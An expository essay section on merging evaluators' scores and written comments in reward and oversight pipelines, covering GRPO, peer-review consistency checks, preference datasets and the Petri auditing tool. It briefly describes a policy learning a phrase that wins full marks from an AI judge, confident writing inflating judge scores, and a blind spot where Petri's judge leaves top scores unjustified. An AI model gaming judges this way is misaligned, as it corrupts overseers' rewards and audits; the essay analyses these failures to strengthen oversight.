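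Tied scores also remove the signal. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie. The six answers at 0.8 each get an advantage of +0.47, so the policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the six is best. If one of the six counts patients twice and the evaluator mentions it in the comments, adding the text-implied score would break the tie.

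Breaking ties with a text-implied score works only if the comments carry real information, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 8, 8, 8 and 8.1 get the same advantages as four with 8, 8, 8 and 10. When every numeric score in a group ties, a text-implied score therefore has the same effect at a weight of 0.1 as at a weight of 1, and small differences in politeness could determine the whole update. *EFRame* (2025) describes a similar problem with a bonus for short answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the bonus differs, so training can reward wrong answers for being short.

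One remedy is to leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that doing so improved the quality and variety of a policy's answers when a learned reward model supplied the rewards. The paper attributes this to division magnifying noise when rewards are close together, as lenient scores tend to be. Division can help when the rewards are reliable.

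Subtracting the mean can also remove deserved criticism. If all eight analyses count patients twice and the expert deducts six points from each, the subtraction cancels those deductions just as it would cancel leniency. The expert's comments can still help if the policy uses them to revise its answers, but turning them into rewards won't help.

A penalty for repeating another answer has the same problem in a group of two, because both answers receive the penalty. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO ignores a bonus for variety in groups of two and gives it less than half its proper weight in larger groups. They trained a policy to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. With two answers per question, GRPO increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while their corrected method reduced it to 0.08.

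### When evaluators and policies adapt

The best weights stay best only while the errors stay the same. Suppose a company starts basing bonuses on comments, and managers respond by exaggerating their praise, some more than others. If this raises the variance of the comments' error from 0.5 to 2, picking the best of 16 with the old weights yields 1.25, no better than using the score alone. Shifting weight toward the score would raise the result to 1.37, but it would also give managers more reason to inflate the score.

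The economics paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) explains that when decisions respond more strongly to data that people can manipulate, people manipulate it more and it becomes less informative. A decision-maker may therefore do better by committing to give such data less weight than a statistical fit would suggest. For an oversight pipeline, this means giving less weight to whichever signal, comments or scores, people can manipulate more easily. However, the theory concerns people who respond to incentives, and a policy in training adapts differently.

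A policy can learn to exploit the weights given to each signal without having access to them. Suppose one output in a hundred contains a phrase that makes an AI judge give full marks. A pipeline that picks the best of 16 outputs has a 15% chance of having such a phrase among its candidates. One that trains on many thousands of outputs will almost certainly encounter it, and each reward makes the phrase more common. The error in the judge's score grows during training, but the weights still reflect its accuracy at the start.

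Engineers can re-estimate the weights with fresh expert evaluations of the policy's latest outputs, much as Ye and Benton updated their graders. They can also leave one signal out of the reward and use it only for checking. Training then does not directly optimise for that signal, although some tricks would distort both signals. Confident writing, for example, raised AI judges' scores and made their critiques more favourable.

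### Average, ask or get a second opinion

In the simple model, the estimate's error has a variance of 1/4 whether the two signals agree or are far apart, so the pipeline should just average them. A mismatch becomes informative once we allow for blunders, such as reading the scale upside down or typing the wrong number.

Suppose one evaluation in 20 contains a blunder that raises the variance of the score's error from 1 to 9. The table gives the chance of a blunder for gaps of different sizes.

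| Gap between score and text-implied score | Chance of a blunder |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 96% |

The earlier example, with a score of 1.5 and a text-implied score of −0.5, has a gap of 2. That is hardly more suspicious than no gap, so averaging the two scores is reasonable. Following up every gap above 3 would mean querying about 3,000 of every 100,000 evaluations. Just over half of the queried evaluations would contain blunders, but the check would catch only a third of all blunders. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would catch half of all blunders but quadruple the number of queries.

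The easiest follow-up is to have another person or model read the comments, because the first reader may have misunderstood them. If the comments and score still seem to disagree, and the likely cause is a slip or an unusual view of what matters, it makes sense to ask the evaluator. NIH panel members do this informally when they challenge a score that doesn't fit the comments. A specific question, such as whether the double-counting invalidates the main comparison, will probably reveal more than a request to make the score and comments agree.

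A second evaluator is the better choice if the first has something to gain from the result or would probably just defend the score. The second evaluator shouldn't see the first one's score, because NIH reviewers moved towards each other's scores without agreeing any better with other panels.

Some mismatches should be settled by checking the facts instead of averaging. If the expert gives the drug-trial analysis an 8 and the comments imply a 2, any average makes the analysis look mediocre, when someone could check whether the same forty patients are in both groups.

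A fixed weighted average can hide a fatal flaw even when the comments and scores agree. AIPR, a tool that reviews research papers, gives rigour only 17% of the weight in its overall score. Georgantas (2026) tested it on 300 ICLR submissions in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*. A paper with 0 out of 100 for rigour and 90 for everything else would get 74 overall, which would have put it in the top fifth. In practice, the model would probably give such a paper lower scores on other criteria too.

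Georgantas, who develops the tool, recommends using the score only to flag weak papers for a second look. This use is more suitable because a person can correct a false alarm. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample.

When a pipeline has a limited budget for second opinions, its designers must choose which cases get one. Landesberg found that choosing cases where the judge's scores were close together worked poorly. Choosing cases where repeated judgments disagreed worked better, but it captured only 26% of the benefit of perfect choices. For low-stakes work, choosing cases at random was hard to beat. We might expect this from the simple model, where a second opinion reduces uncertainty equally in every case. But the second opinion's effect on the decision still varies, so the best cases to send are those where the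 score and the comments would lead to different decisions.

### Checking paper reviews for contradictions

In 2016, NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had the data to check reviewers' answers automatically for contradictions. Reviewers scored each paper on four qualities, could flag a fatal flaw, and were later asked to rank all the papers they had reviewed. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, looked for these contradictions among the 2,189 reviewers who provided rankings.

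In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four qualities but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a fatal flaw above one without. These came from 176 reviewers, or 8% of those who provided rankings. The team suggests that either the reviews were careless or the four qualities left out something that mattered. A reviewer might also sincerely prefer an original paper with a serious flaw to a sound but trivial one.

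Shah and colleagues recommend contacting the reviewer automatically or having the area chair investigate. They ran the check after the conference had made its decisions, so nobody asked the reviewers, and we don't know how many would have changed their answers. The check also didn't use the written comments. One advantage is that it needs no language model, because a fatal-flaw box records the most important part of a comment in a form that a simple program can compare with a ranking.

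In 2025, ICLR tried to improve its reviewers' comments. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews for AI feedback. The system privately sent reviewers requests to clarify vague criticisms, pointed out passages they might have missed and flagged unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% edited their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group.

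The edits seem to have improved the reviews. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the edited review in 89 of 100 cases, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Neither average scores nor acceptance rates changed significantly.

Each review took a minute to process and cost about 50 cents, or roughly $11,000 for the whole trial. The system failed its own quality tests on 829 reviews, which received no feedback. It had no access to the scores, so it couldn't question a reviewer who listed fatal flaws but recommended acceptance. Adding that check would cost little, but the trial didn't test whether reviewers would respond by reconsidering the score or softening the comments.

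### Written reasons in preference data and model audits

Collecting reasons for preference labels is expensive, and a dataset's creators may not use them to check the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of answers and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. The paper reports 40,476 samples, which implies at least 121,000 explanations.

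The team handled disagreement using only the labels. For each pair, they kept the three labels that agreed most and discarded the sample if even those were too far apart. Suppose three annotators prefer the well-written drug-trial analysis and a fourth strongly prefers the other because the first counts patients twice. The filter drops the fourth label, even though it has the best reason. Agreement among the filtered labels is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but part of that comes from removing labels that disagreed. Reading the explanations before discarding outliers would take more work and might save some of the most useful labels.

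The explanations can also show what annotators say they care about. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the explanations for an earlier dataset. About 90% mentioned factors related to the substance of the answers, 6% mentioned style and 1% mentioned signs of flattery. This is some evidence that the guidelines worked, but annotators may not notice or admit that style influenced them.

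Petri is an open-source tool that tests AI models for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model plays the user in a simulated scenario, the model being tested responds, and a third model scores the transcript and gives its reasons. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now runs the tool, and its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 aspects of behaviour that the judge can score from 1 to 10. A full run typically takes a few hours and covers more than 170 scenarios, which produces about 6,500 scores, too many for most teams to check by hand.

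The justifications cite specific messages, so someone who doubts a score can check the evidence directly. But Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge justifies only scores above 1. For most aspects, 1 is the best possible score, so when the judge overlooks bad behaviour, there is no justification to check. The judge also writes a general summary and lists notable moments, which might reveal the problem. Requiring reasons for a random sample of 1s would give auditors more to check with little extra work for the judge.

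Meridian Labs also advises users to rely on differences between runs rather than absolute scores, because judges aren't perfectly calibrated. As in GRPO, this removes the effect of a judge's leniency only if the judge is equally lenient toward both runs. Users can also have another judge score the same transcripts without repeating the test.

### Editing the words to fit the number

Evaluators who know that a mismatch between their comments and scores will prompt questions can avoid those questions by editing the comments to match. NIH asks reviewers to edit their comments when their scores change, and company supervisors and AI judges also seem to fit what they write to their scores.

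If every evaluator in the simple model edits the comments until they imply exactly the given score, the mismatches disappear, but the expected quality of the best of 16 outputs falls from 1.53 to 1.25 because the comments no longer add information. Judging the pipeline by its mismatch rate would make this decline look like an improvement.

Pipelines can reduce the damage by saving the original score and comments and adding any later explanation separately. Not penalising evaluators for honest mismatches also helps. The same applies to AI judges, because rewarding a judge only for consistency could teach it to write critiques that defend its scores. Engineers would need to check both signals regularly against independent expert evaluations, which cost more than counting mismatches but can reveal when both signals are wrong.
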